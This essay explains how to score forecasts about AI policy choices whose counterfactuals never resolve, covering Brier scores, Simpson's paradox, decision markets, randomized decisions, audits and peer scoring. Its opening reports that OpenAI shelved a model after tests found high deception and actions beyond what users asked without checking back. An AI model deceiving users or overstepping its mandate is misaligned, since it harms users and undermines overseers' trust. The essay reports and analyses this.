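# Forecasting the effects of AI policy choices when counterfactuals never resolve

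## Why forecasts about AI policy choices often cannot be checked

Policy forecasting means estimating how likely an outcome is under each option open to a decision maker. In AI policy, the decision makers are mostly governments and the companies that build AI models, and their options include pausing the training of new models and releasing or withholding a model. OpenAI faced such a choice in September 2026. It had planned to bring a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company saw high levels of deception and found that the model would go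 beyond what a user had asked without checking back.

Suppose that a week earlier, one forecaster had estimated a 2% chance that releasing the model would lead to a serious security incident within a year, and another had estimated 40%. Nobody will ever learn which of them was closer. OpenAI released a sibling model, GPT-6 Astra, that same month, but its record is evidence about a different model. A later release of a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra would also be a different event from the October release that OpenAI called off. Forecasts of what users lost because of the decision have the same problem.

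### Three obstacles

A *branch* is one of the courses events could take, depending on which policy someone chooses, and a *counterfactual* is a claim about a branch that nobody took. The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, is on an unobserved branch. The problem of checking counterfactuals is much older than AI. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), a paper about prediction for self-driving cars, restates the statistician Paul Holland's point that we can observe only one potential outcome per unit. The unit might be a patient, who either takes a drug or does not. Medical researchers get around this by giving the drug to some patients and not others, then comparing averages. For a decision about the most capable AI models, the unit may be the whole world, in which case there is no second unit to compare it with.

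The same paper sets out the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy of questions. Questions at the lowest level are about which things tend to occur together, those at the middle level are about what an intervention would do, and those at the top are about what would have happened in a particular episode had someone acted differently. Information from a lower level is not generally enough to answer a question at a higher one, so even a perfect record of everything that happened after the model was shelved would not show what releasing it would have done. A top-level question can be answered exactly by inferring the hidden circumstances from what did happen, replacing the action, and running the same causal mechanism forward, but this requires knowing the mechanism. Nobody knows the mechanism that determines how users, attackers and rival companies react to a new model. Data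 and partial assumptions can still sometimes confine the answer to a range.

Other forecasts cannot be checked even when people make the choice the forecast is about. If a company releases a model and the result is a catastrophe large enough to destroy markets, institutions or the forecasters themselves, there may be no *settlement*, which is the paying or scoring of forecasters once a question has an agreed answer. A person who bet on survival collects if the world survives, but a person who bet on a catastrophe that prevents settlement never collects.

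Some answers also **come too late**. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) points out that the correct answer to a long-run question may be decades away, and gives the example of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. That question will eventually have an answer under the policies actually adopted, but the officials setting this year's pandemic budget cannot use it, and a forecaster has little reason to work hard for a score that may arrive after their death.

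The obstacles can occur separately. A forecast of how many complaints GPT-6.1 Astra would have drawn in its first month involves no catastrophe or long wait, but nobody can check it because it is counterfactual. A forecast of whether a pause this year would prevent a catastrophe by 2060 faces all three obstacles.

### How forecasters normally earn their scores

Ordinary forecasting questions have a *resolution*, a moment when the question gets an agreed answer. The organizer then scores each forecaster with a formula fixed in advance. One of the best known, for questions with a yes or no answer, is the Brier score. Let f be the probability the forecaster reported, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In the version that Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use, where higher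 is better, the score is

S(f, y) = −(f − y)².

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident wrong one scores −1. (Many tournaments drop the minus sign and reward the lowest number.)

Take a forecaster who believes there is a 20% chance that a newly released model will cause a serious incident within a year. Reporting 20% gives an expected score of

0.2 × −(0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × −(0.2 − 0)² = −0.128 − 0.032 = −0.16.

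Perhaps the forecaster works for the company and would like to sound reassuring. A report of 5% changes the expected score to −0.1825. An alarmist report of 40% gives −0.20. Both are worse than honesty, and the algebra shows why no other number can do better. If the forecaster's true belief is p, the expected score is

−[(p − f)² + p(1 − p)].

The term p(1 − p) is the uncertainty in the event itself, which f does not affect. The term (p − f)² is the penalty for reporting something other than one's belief, and it is zero only when f = p. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters expect to do best by reporting their true belief. It is *strictly proper* if they expect every other report to do worse, as with the Brier score.

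All of this depends on the outcome y. Without it, the organizer can only pay everyone the same or pay on some other basis, and the forecaster who gave the reassuring 5% is not penalized for it. Karger and colleagues describe objective accuracy as the gold standard for identifying skilled forecasters and motivating them to put in effort. When a field's questions never resolve, its forecasters cannot build track records, so a decision maker cannot tell a careful analyst from one who is merely confident.

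Outcomes that are missing selectively do more harm than outcomes that are missing altogether. Suppose forecasts of a catastrophe are scored only if it does not occur (y = 0). If a forecaster believes its probability is p and reports f, the part of the expected score that depends on f is −(1 − p)f². This is highest at f = 0 whatever the forecaster believes, so someone who thinks extinction has a 20% chance gets the best expected score by reporting zero.

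Another problem arises when forecasts guide the choice, because a forecaster can then gain by lying. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, given here with two safety programs in place of the abstract options. Program A has a 50% chance of success and program B a 25% chance. An official will fund whichever program has the higher forecast and score the forecaster only on that one. An honest forecaster gets A funded and expects a Brier score of −0.25, because a 50% chance is the hardest to predict. A forecaster who falsely reports 20% for A and truthfully reports 25% for B gets B funded and expects a better score, about −0.19. The official has then funded the worse program, and the lie about A will never be discovered because A was not funded.

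Boeken and colleagues call a set of forecasts *observationally correct* if it is right about every option that has some chance of being taken, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the options that have none. The dishonest forecaster's forecasts are observationally correct but not counterfactually correct. They show that when the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no proper scoring rule can single out honest forecasts about the rejected options. Decision markets, in which the prices of bets on each option guide the choice, have the same problem.

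### Conditional and causal forecasts

When it is uncertain whether a policy will be adopted, organizers often ask how likely an outcome is if the policy is adopted and how likely it is if not. One of the two questions will resolve whatever the decision. Each answer is a *conditional forecast*, such as P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y in worlds where someone happens to adopt policy X. A decision maker needs a *causal forecast*, P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone imposes X, which can differ greatly from P(Y | X).

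*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, takes the position of a policymaker deciding whether to back a pause on frontier AI training, legislated in the United States before the end of 2026. FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, how likely it was that more than $1 billion in damages would be attributed to an event primarily caused by AI if the pause passed, and if it did not. The model gave a 62% chance with the pause and 8% without it.

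These numbers are misleading if read as advice, because they make a pause seem to multiply the danger almost eightfold. In its written reasoning, the model gave a pause a 1.5% chance, since the government opposed one and had only weeks left to act, and it described a world with a pause as "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock". The same shock would cause the damages and push Congress to legislate. FutureSearch considers the forecast well reasoned and the question flawed. That seems right, and it makes the problem harder, because a more skilled forecaster would give an equally misleading answer.

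Judging by the model's own numbers, we could also have learned little from a score here. Together, they imply an overall disaster probability of about 8.8%, of which worlds with a pause contribute less than one percentage point. The model estimated a 98.5% chance that the 62% forecast would never be checked against an outcome.

An example with invented numbers shows how far such forecasts can mislead. In 9,000 of 10,000 possible worlds, the coming year is calm and legislators rarely pause AI training. In the other 1,000, an early shock occurs, such as a major cyberattack by AI agents, and legislators often pause training. A pause reduces the risk of a later disaster in both kinds of world.

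| State of the world | Worlds with a pause | Disasters with a pause | Worlds without a pause | Disasters without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (9,000 worlds) | 100 | 3 (3%) | 8,900 | 445 (5%) |
| Shock (1,000 worlds) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 600 | 420 (70%) |
| All (10,000 worlds) | 500 | 203 (40.6%) | 9,500 | 865 (9.1%) |

The pause lowers the risk from 5% to 3% in calm worlds and from 70% to 50% after a shock. Yet the correct conditional forecasts, in the bottom row, are 40.6% with a pause and 9.1% without one. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because 80% of the worlds with a pause are shock worlds, compared with about 6% of the worlds without one.

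To get the causal forecasts, impose the same policy on all 10,000 worlds. A universal pause gives 3% of 9,000 plus 50% of 1,000, which is 770 disasters, or 7.7%. With no pause anywhere there are 450 plus 700, or 11.5%. In symbols, with s standing for the state of the world,

P(Y | X) = Σ P(s | X) · P(Y | X, s)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(s) · P(Y | X, s).

Both forecasts use the same risks but weight them differently. The conditional forecast weights each state by how common it is among worlds that adopt the policy, while the causal forecast weights it by how common it is overall. The two agree when the choice of policy is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. It is easy to correct the conditional forecast here because the table lists every relevant state, but someone reading a real pair of forecasts sees only the bottom row.

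The error can also run the other way, so there is no standard correction. A country that pauses AI development in calm times may have unusually competent regulators who would have kept the risk low anyway. Conditional forecasts would then overstate how much the pause reduces risk.

Karger and colleagues describe the same problem in pandemic policy. A forecaster who is sure that mask mandates save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments impose mandates when deaths are high. They propose asking what would happen if the government brought in the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged in the short run. This wording addresses the policy's causal effect, but the question will almost never resolve, since the government usually does not act this way, and if it does, the outcome without the policy is still unknown. An organizer must therefore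 choose between a question that sometimes resolves but may mislead and one that covers what the decision maker wants to know but cannot be scored in the usual way. FutureSearch proposes a similar remedy, in which an AI forecaster acts as an adviser to the person deciding, but did not apply it to the pause example.

### The main responses, and what would show that they work

Researchers have tried several ways around these obstacles. One is to make a choice partly by lottery, or to find the true answers to a random sample of questions, so that every forecast has some chance of being checked. For catastrophes, a bettor who doubts that the world will survive can be paid in advance and repay the money later if it does. Peer scoring compares forecasts with other people's forecasts instead of the missing outcome. Researchers can also measure a proxy that is easier to observe and use it to estimate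 the outcome they care about. An organizer can also question experts or AI systems in a structured way and, instead of scoring their forecasts, rely on the procedure and on the forecasters' records elsewhere.

Any of these methods could fail on unanswerable questions without anyone noticing, so they have to be tested on questions whose answers researchers have or will get. Karger and colleagues tested a form of peer scoring this way. They randomly assigned forecasters to be paid for predicting their peers' forecasts, to be scored against outcomes in the ordinary way, or to face no accountability for accuracy. The questions later resolved, so the researchers could compare the groups' errors. Without the unaccountable group, a good result might have shown only that the forecasters were good. The researchers used the method on questions without known answers only in a second study, which covered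 the effects of 13 US government policies on deaths from COVID-19.

That first study checked forecasts of what would happen, so it leaves open whether people can forecast what a policy would *cause*. Randomized trials can help test this. Chance decides who receives the treatment, so the average outcome in the untreated group stands in for what would have happened to the treated group without it. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) describes a large test built this way, with 14,103 questions drawn from the preregistrations of 39 papers, which are plans the researchers filed in advance. Claude Opus 5 proposed the questions and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviewed them, and neither received the papers with the results. Each question needed an identifiable intervention, an outcome, a population and a numerical scale. A forecaster who does well on these questions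 has shown some skill at estimating P(Y | do(X)).

It is uncertain how much of that skill would carry over to forecasting the effects of a pause on AI training. Trials in economics compare many people or firms and produce results soon enough for researchers to wait for them. A pause would happen once, to everyone, and the outcome that worries people most has no precedent. Testing forecasters on rare outcomes, long delays and decisions with few comparable cases would therefore be more informative than further tests on easy questions. Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than either kind of test, since people who share a mistaken picture of how governments or AI companies behave will make the same error.

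## Theory: randomizing the decision or the check

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson traces *decision markets*, whose prices guide a choice between options, to an article he published in 1999. He calls their use in government *futarchy*. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to let a company release a new AI model. It opens one market on whether a serious incident will occur within a year if the company releases the model, and another on whether one will occur if the company holds it back. The regulator compares the prices, makes its choice and cancels all bets in the market for the option it rejected.

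Hanson's 2002 slides *Conditional Markets* show how to build such a market for a troop movement that might lead to war. For $1, a bank sells a pair of assets: one pays $1 if the troops move, and the other pays $1 if they stay. The bank will also split the "troops move" asset into one that pays if they move and war follows, and one that pays if they move and war does not follow. If traders will swap one "move and war" asset for 0.3 of a "troops move" asset, they estimate a 30% chance of war after a troop movement. If the troops stay, both assets in the swap are worthless, so the swap makes no difference, and anyone who kept the "troops stay" asset gets the dollar back.

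Cancelling bets in this way causes two problems. A trader may profit from lying to steer the choice, and even when traders are honest, prices may reflect the circumstances in which an option gets chosen instead of its effects.

### How lying can pay

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a project manager who will hire one of two developers. The markets put the chance of finishing on time at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B, and the manager will hire whoever has the higher figure when trading stops. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. The market pays each forecaster the score of their new forecast minus the score of the previous one.

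With the Brier score, moving A from 60% to 70% gains 0.07 points if A finishes on time and loses 0.13 if A is late. An expert who believes 70% is correct expects to gain 0.01 points. An honest expert gains nothing, however, because the manager hires B and cancels the bets on A, and the expert had nothing to add about B. If the expert instead pushes B down to 65%, the manager hires A, who has a 70% chance of finishing on time, instead of B, who has an 80% chance. The expert can then expect the 0.01 points and loses no points for lying about B, because the manager cancels that market.

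People with bad news face the same temptation. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths, but an expert has learned that solar's true chance is only one-third. If the expert reports this, the company invests in wind and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and the expert expects to gain 2/9 of a point on the quadratic score, a rescaled Brier score. In an AI market, a trader who discovers that a model is much more dangerous than its price suggests would be in the same position, because the trader can profit from the discovery only if the regulator allows the release.

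Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring formula can remove this problem as long as the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. The problem can arise even when the trader doesn't care which option is chosen. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes the manipulator in their result as neutral and fully informed, and still calls making real decisions this way a hard problem.

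### How honest prices can mislead

Market prices are conditional forecasts, so even prices that reflect what traders believe can mislead about a decision's effects, as Claude Opus 5's forecasts about a pause did. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, made this argument using a US presidential election. Dynomight's post *Prediction market does not imply causation* describes a 2022 market whose prices implied an 18% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and a 5.4% chance if it did not. The gap might arise only because a declaration would reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive.

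Dynomight argues that letting the prices make the decision is not enough, even though it removes the influence of the leaders' temperament, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A day before trading ends, the organizer reveals which. When trading ends, the organizer flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin.

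Before the reveal, a contract on coin B is worth almost $1. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organizer will flip it and the buyer will win. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund. Coin B therefore trades far above coin A, even though A is more likely to land heads. In this version, the reveal corrects the prices before the decision.

They need not do so if the closing time is random. In a second version, each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organizer reveals the nature of coin B. In 1,000 runs of this game, about 500 would close before any reveal. Suppose coin B is ahead in all of those runs, so the organizer flips it 500 times and gets 295 heads. In the other 500 runs the reveal comes first, and the organizer flips coin B only in the 295 where it always lands heads. That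 makes 590 heads in 795 flips, so a contract on B is worth about 74 cents. This is more than the other coin's 60 cents, so B is ahead as assumed, and the organizer flips the worse coin in half of all runs.

Dynomight has also argued that no change to the payouts can fix this. Suppose the organizer cancels all bets on a policy if its final price is below some threshold. Two traders agree on how likely the price is to reach the threshold and on everything that would happen if it did. They disagree only about what the policy would do if the price fell short. Both expect the same return from any bet under any payout formula, because they get their money back in the cases they disagree about. They will therefore bid the same amount despite having different beliefs about the policy's average effect, so no formula can make every trader bid their estimate of that effect.

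Hanson agrees that the coin prices are badly biased and that acting on them would be a mistake, but he attributes the bias to new information arriving after traders set a price and before someone decides. Organizers can avoid this by letting insiders trade and announcing the moment of decision shortly beforehand. If the right moment is uncertain, they can hold a fresh market at each possible decision time, with the options of choosing coin A, choosing coin B, or waiting. A contract on choosing B today would then be worth 59 cents, because no later reveal could affect whether the bet stands.

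Other defenders add that a trader whose own bid would push an option into the lead cannot treat that lead as a sign that somebody else knows better, and so should bid only what the option seems to be worth. This argument holds only if the trader expects to be the last to move the price, which nobody can count on when the closing time is random.

Hanson's defence assumes that the decision reflects no relevant information that the prices lack, whereas Dynomight's examples assume that traders expect such information to arrive after they bet and to influence which option wins. Dynomight's assumption seems more realistic for government decisions about AI, because officials deciding on a pause would have classified briefings and could act in any week of the year. A similar problem could arise even if prices alone determined the decision, since many traders might each hold a little evidence about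 how dangerous current models are. If they expect "pause" to win mainly when the combined evidence is alarming, they will price the "pause" contracts as if it is, and a useful pause could lose to doing nothing.

Both sides agree that prices conditional on a random decision are free of this bias. Dynomight proposes rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the decision maker chooses freely, with the prices available as a guide. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin flip determines the decision.

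Hanson's post *Decision Selection Bias* proposes a less harmful method, which is to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise have approved. Failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. But a commenter on the post suggested that the bets may have to be conditional on random rejection. If a change has an even chance of approval, random rejection accounts for only about 5% of the worlds in which the change does not happen, and ordinary rejection accounts for the rest. A price conditional on "no change" would therefore still mostly reflect ordinary rejections. The method works better for changes that are almost certain to be approved. With a 99% chance of approval, random rejection accounts for about 83% of the worlds without the change.

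### Why every option needs some chance

In the decision markets that Chen and colleagues studied, the decision maker publishes a rule in advance that uses the final forecasts to set the probability of choosing each option. They proved that reporting honestly can be every expert's single best strategy if and only if the rule always gives every option a chance above zero.

The proof that a positive chance is *necessary* takes three steps. Suppose the rule gives one option, say a pause, no chance at all.

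1. Take two experts who disagree about the effects of a pause and agree about everything else. The pause will not happen, so for any given report both expect the same score.
2. Compare what each expects from reporting honestly. One of them must do at least as well as the other.
3. The other can copy that expert's report and expect the same score, which is no worse than the score for honesty. Honesty is therefore not strictly best for this expert.

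Dynomight's proof has much the same structure. The assumption that the organizer always cancels bets below the threshold gives the policy a zero chance in some cases.

To show that a positive chance is also *sufficient*, Chen and colleagues gave a formula. Let d be the chance of the option that the lottery picks, and let s be any strictly proper score for the forecast about that option. Pay the expert

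s / d.

An option with probability d of being picked pays s / d if it is picked, where s is the forecast's ordinary score, so it adds d × (s / d) = s to the expert's expected payment. The expected payment is therefore the sum of the ordinary scores for all the options, as if the decision maker were going to try every option and score every forecast. An expert can no longer gain by influencing the lottery, because halving an option's chance of being picked doubles its payment. Statisticians call this kind of correction inverse-probability weighting.

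The theorem assumes that experts are risk-neutral, think about one report at a time, and care which option wins only insofar as it affects their score. The last assumption will often fail in AI policy, because many of the best-informed people work for companies with a stake in the decision. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes the conflict between being scored for accuracy and having a stake in the decision as the defining problem of this area.

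### What a 1% chance costs

Suppose the project manager now hires the developer with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. Scores for the unlikely developer are multiplied by 100, and scores for the likely one by 1/0.99. The table compares the honest report with the lie that used to score better.

| | Honest report (A 70%, B 80%) | Lie (A 70%, B 65%) |
|---|---|---|
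| Likely choice | B | A |
| Expected score from A's market | 1% × 100 × 0.01 = 0.01 | 99% × (1/0.99) × 0.01 = 0.01 |
| Expected score from B's market | 0 | 1% × 100 × (−0.0225) = −0.0225 |
| Total | 0.01 | −0.0125 |

The lie about B now has a 1% chance of being scored, with a penalty 100 times larger, so lying is a losing strategy. Randomizing does little harm to the manager's hiring, since a 1% chance of getting a developer who is 10 percentage points worse lowers the chance of finishing on time by only 0.1 percentage points.

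The payments, however, are risky for the expert. An honest expert usually gets nothing, because the manager usually hires B. In the 1% of cases where the manager hires A, the expert gains 7 points if A is on time and loses 13 if A is late. At $1,000 a point, the expert earns $10 on average but has a 0.3% chance of losing $13,000. Many people would refuse to take part, or would shade their forecasts to reduce the risk.

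The manager also has to budget for the worst case. If someone moves the forecast for A from 60% to 0% and A does finish late, the ordinary score improves by 0.36 points. The manager divides this by d, A's chance of being chosen, and so could owe 36 points if d is 1%, 360 if it is 0.1%, and 3,600 if it is 0.01%. The largest possible payment grows without limit as d approaches zero. Chen and colleagues show that every decision market with strict incentives for honesty has this property, so using a different score would not avoid it.

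They also reverse the calculation to find the smallest chance the decision maker can give an option, which is the largest unmultiplied payment for that option divided by the available budget. The largest payment is 0.36 points for A and, starting from 80%, 0.64 points for B. A manager with 36 points to spend must give A at least a 1% chance and B about 1.8%, and can assign the remaining 97% to whichever looks better. With a budget of one point, the minimum chances are 36% and 64%, which add up to 100%, so the forecasts could not influence the choice.

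Some later work has made these markets more practical. Chen and colleagues had worried that traders would face contracts with variable payouts or large upfront costs. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) presents a version in which people trade securities and expect the same payoffs as under the scoring formula, though the distribution of actual payoffs may differ. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that moves the market creator's risk to a third party. This would help a regulator with a small budget, but the insurer would still have to be able to make the rare, enormous payment.

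Dynomight's die scheme leaves out the multiplication. This doesn't make lies profitable, because the bets count only when a coin flip decides, whatever the prices are. But it weakens every incentive by a factor of 20, which matters if somebody has an interest in the outcome. Suppose a company would gain $10 million from a favourable decision, and officials follow the prices unless the die comes up 20. The company can place bets that would lose $20 million if they stood. They stand one time in 20, so the expected cost of the manipulation is only $1 million. Multiplying the stakes by 20 raises the expected cost to $20 million, but then honest traders must also be able to cover bets 20 times as large.

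### Paying an adviser with shares

A decision maker who refuses to randomize can ask for less information. Othman and Sandholm showed in a simple case that a single expert can have good reason to name the best option, even when the decision maker always follows the advice. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, works out how much more such an expert will reveal. The expert recommends an option and predicts its results, the decision maker follows the recommendation, and payment depends on the prediction and the outcome. Apart from the recommendation itself, a payment rule can strictly reward the expert for honestly reporting the recommended option's *expected utility* (its average value to the decision maker), but nothing else about the outcome.

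Rewarding accuracy about anything else encourages the expert to recommend whatever is easiest to predict. Suppose the best option has four equally likely outcomes, and a poor option is certain to have a bad outcome. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast for the best option scores 0.25 points on average. An honest forecast for the poor option scores 1 point, so the expert recommends the poor option.

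The payment rules that work are equivalent to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose each share pays $1 if the developer finishes on time, and the manager sells the first for 1 cent, the second for 2 cents and so on. If the expert recommends A, which has a 70% chance of finishing on time, the expert does best to buy 70 shares, for an expected profit of $24.15. If the expert recommends B, which has an 80% chance, the best purchase is 80 shares, for an expected profit of $31.60. The expert therefore does best by recommending B, and the number of shares bought tells the manager that the chance is 80%.

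The manager learns nothing about A this way. When more than two outcomes are possible, the manager also does not learn how likely each one is. A regulator could learn which option an adviser thinks best on balance without learning the adviser's probability of a catastrophe. The shares must also be in the outcome the regulator cares about, whereas stock in an AI company is a share in its profits. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that when there are several experts, none of them may profit from the project's failure, which rules out the bets sceptics would place against it in an ordinary market. Their scheme also cannot reserve its rewards for experts whose information changes the decision.

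### Random audits

Some questions have answers that already exist but are expensive to find. In a *random audit*, the organizer collects forecasts on all the questions, then pays to find the answers to a random sample and scores only the forecasts on those questions. Suppose a regulator wants to know which of 200 AI products a skilled team could trick into giving dangerous instructions within a week. Testing one costs $50,000, so testing all 200 would cost $10 million. The regulator could instead collect forecasts for all 200 and test 10 at random, for $500,000.

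If every question has the same 5% chance of an audit, a forecaster's expected score is 5% of what it would be with full checking. Because every expected score shrinks by the same proportion, honest reporting is still the best strategy. The incentive is weaker, but the organizer can restore it by multiplying the scores by 20. The organizer has to select the questions to audit after the forecasts are final, or forecasters will work only on the questions they know will count.

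Multiplication becomes essential when the chance of an audit depends on the forecast. If only the products that forecasters consider risky are tested, a forecaster can avoid ever being shown wrong about a product by calling it safe. Dynomight describes a fix for a similar problem, in which a blogger wants to read appeals from banned commenters only if a market gives them at least a 25% chance of success. The blogger reads every appeal that meets this threshold and a random one in ten of those below it. Bets on the appeals below the threshold are ten times larger, which makes a bettor's expected gain the same on either side, so bettors have no reason to push an appeal across it.

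Random audits use the same arithmetic as Chen and colleagues' lottery, but the lottery changes what happens in the world, while an audit only reveals what is already true. An auditor could test GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI shelved, in a laboratory and settle forecasts about that test. But the arithmetic divides by the chance that a forecast will be checked, so it can't be used for forecasts about the cancelled October release, where that chance is zero.

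### Which AI policies could be randomized

A lottery is most practical when a policy applies to many separate people, companies or places and someone can reverse it.

| Policy | What a lottery could decide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to a restricted model | Which eligible applicants get it first | Effects spread to those still waiting |
| Regional rollout | The order of the regions | There are few regions, and users get around borders |
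| Inspections of AI companies | Which sites inspectors visit, and when | Companies may learn the schedule |
| A worldwide pause on training | Whether the pause happens | There is only one world, and no single authority to run the draw |
| Publishing a model's weights | Whether or when to publish | Nobody can recall the copies |

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission. The developer could use a lottery to decide whether to publish them in March or September, but this would test only the effect of a six-month delay.

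One random draw is enough to give forecasters an incentive to report honestly, as long as every option has a real chance of being chosen. But measuring a policy's effect takes many draws, and a worldwide pause would allow only one.

Dynomight proposes a design for medical and social research that includes many random draws and also uses the forecasts. A funder would collect plans for 100 expensive randomized trials and open a market on the results of each. It would pick five trials at random, run them and settle those bets. It would refund the other bets and use the market prices to choose ten more trials to fund. A government could do the same with 100 modest AI policies, such as reporting rules or training for inspectors.

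Effects that spill over from one group to another complicate these comparisons. Suppose a lottery gives half of a country's hospitals early access to a model that finds security flaws. Over the next year, 4% of the hospitals with access suffer a breach, compared with 8% of those without, so access seems to reduce the rate by 4 percentage points. But the hospitals with access may have reported flaws in software that all the hospitals use. Without the programme, perhaps 10% would have suffered a breach, in which case access reduced the rate by 6 points. Or attackers may have moved from the protected hospitals to the others. Then the rate without the programme might have been 6%, and the true reduction only 2 points. Randomizing whole regions reduces spillovers but leaves fewer units to compare. Forecasts of the difference between the groups can still be scored fairly, but that difference may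 not be the effect officials want to know.

The decision maker must also go through with the draw. Chen and colleagues call it "simply not credible" that a manager would risk hiring the slower developer. A manager who had paid for good forecasts would be strongly tempted to ignore a lottery result that contradicted the forecasts. If traders expect this, the unlikely option effectively has no chance of being chosen, and traders lose their incentive to be honest. A public draw would be more believable if an outside body ran it under a law that officials could not quickly change. Using the system for many small decisions would also help, because officials would have a reputation to protect. An exception for emergencies would undo much of the benefit, because the choice would again depend on private information in the cases that matter most.

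Randomizing also raises an ethical objection, because if one option is forecast to be worse, choosing it by lot means knowingly harming people to improve the forecasts. This objection is weak when an access programme has too few places or there are too few inspectors for every site, since someone has to miss out and a lottery is a fair way to decide who. Hanson's proposal to randomize only by withholding changes also helps in some cases. Withholding a new model at random is usually safe, but withholding a new safety rule exposes people to the danger the rule was meant to prevent.

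The possible harm also limits the use of a lottery. Suppose forecasters agree that releasing a model carries a 10% chance of an incident costing $10 billion. A 1% chance of releasing it anyway has an expected cost of $10 million, which a government might accept for a system that improved many later decisions. If the 10% were instead a chance of human extinction, the same lottery would add a 0.1% chance of extinction. Cutting the chance of release to one in a million would lower the added risk to one in ten million, but the organizer would then have to multiply the scores for that option by a million.

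## Theory: scoring forecasters against one another

Lotteries and audits cannot show what would have followed from an option that officials have already rejected. Paying every forecaster the same fee for predictions about such an option gives nobody a reason to put in the effort that careful forecasting takes. Lehmann (2025) makes this point in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, which reviews more than 25 alternatives to a flat fee. Peer scoring gives forecasters a reason by using other people's forecasts, which are available within days, in place of the missing outcome. The methods differ mainly in how they construct this substitute.

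### Paying people to agree

In *output agreement*, two people answer the same question separately, and both win a prize if their answers match. The best-known example is the ESP game, which showed two players the same picture and gave them points for typing the same word. Waggoner and Chen (2014) report in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that the game collected labels for more than a hundred million images.

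*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) shows that if a player wins $1 for matching another player's answer, the player's expected winnings in dollars equal the probability of a match. On a yes/no question, honesty therefore maximizes expected winnings only if each player's own evidence makes it more likely than not that the other player has seen the same thing. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) calls this condition strong diagonalization.

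When dangers are rare, rewarding reviewers for matching each other's answers often discourages honesty. Suppose two reviewers examine an AI product, and one product in ten is dangerous. Each reviewer sees warning signs in 80% of dangerous products and 10% of safe ones. A reviewer who sees warning signs should put the chance of danger at 47%, and the chance that the other reviewer also saw them at 0.47 × 0.8 + 0.53 × 0.1, or 43%. If the other reviewer is honest, answering "dangerous" produces a match 43% of the time and answering "safe" produces one 57% of the time. The reviewer therefore does better by answering "safe", even though the warning signs raised the estimated chance of danger from 10% to 47%.

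Specialized knowledge disappears in the same way. Waggoner and Chen's example is a player who recognizes a woodcock but types "bird", because the other player may not know the species. They proved that there is always an *equilibrium* (a situation in which neither player gains by changing only their own answer) where both players give the best answer based on *common knowledge*. Common knowledge is what both know, both know that both know, and so on.

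The players can end up with an even worse outcome, in which both give an answer they know is wrong. Waggoner and Chen give an abstract example that can be restated as a safety question. Suppose a model is unsafe in 40% of cases, safe but ambiguous-looking in 35%, and obviously safe in 25%. The first analyst can always tell whether the model is safe. The second recognizes only the obviously safe cases and otherwise thinks "unsafe" more likely, which is right 53% of the time. When the first analyst sees that a model is safe, there is a 58% chance that the case is ambiguous and the second analyst will say "unsafe". The first analyst therefore always says "unsafe", and the second then does best to always say it too, so both call a model unsafe even when it is obviously safe.

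They could also agree beforehand to say "unsafe" without looking, and win every time. Waggoner and Chen proved that, under very weak conditions, every method without verification has an equilibrium like this, in which the answers carry no information. A designer can only make such an equilibrium less attractive or harder to reach.

### Scoring against the crowd average

One person is a poor substitute for the truth, and the average of a crowd is usually a better one. In 2017 Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed *proxy scoring*, which applies an ordinary proper scoring rule but replaces the outcome with an estimate of it, such as the crowd's average forecast. With the Brier score, a forecaster who reports f when the others average m receives

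−(f − m)².

The forecaster does best by reporting the value they expect the average, m, to have. This value is their true belief if they think the average will reflect everything they know and more. If they expected that average to be lower than their own estimate, they would already have lowered the estimate.

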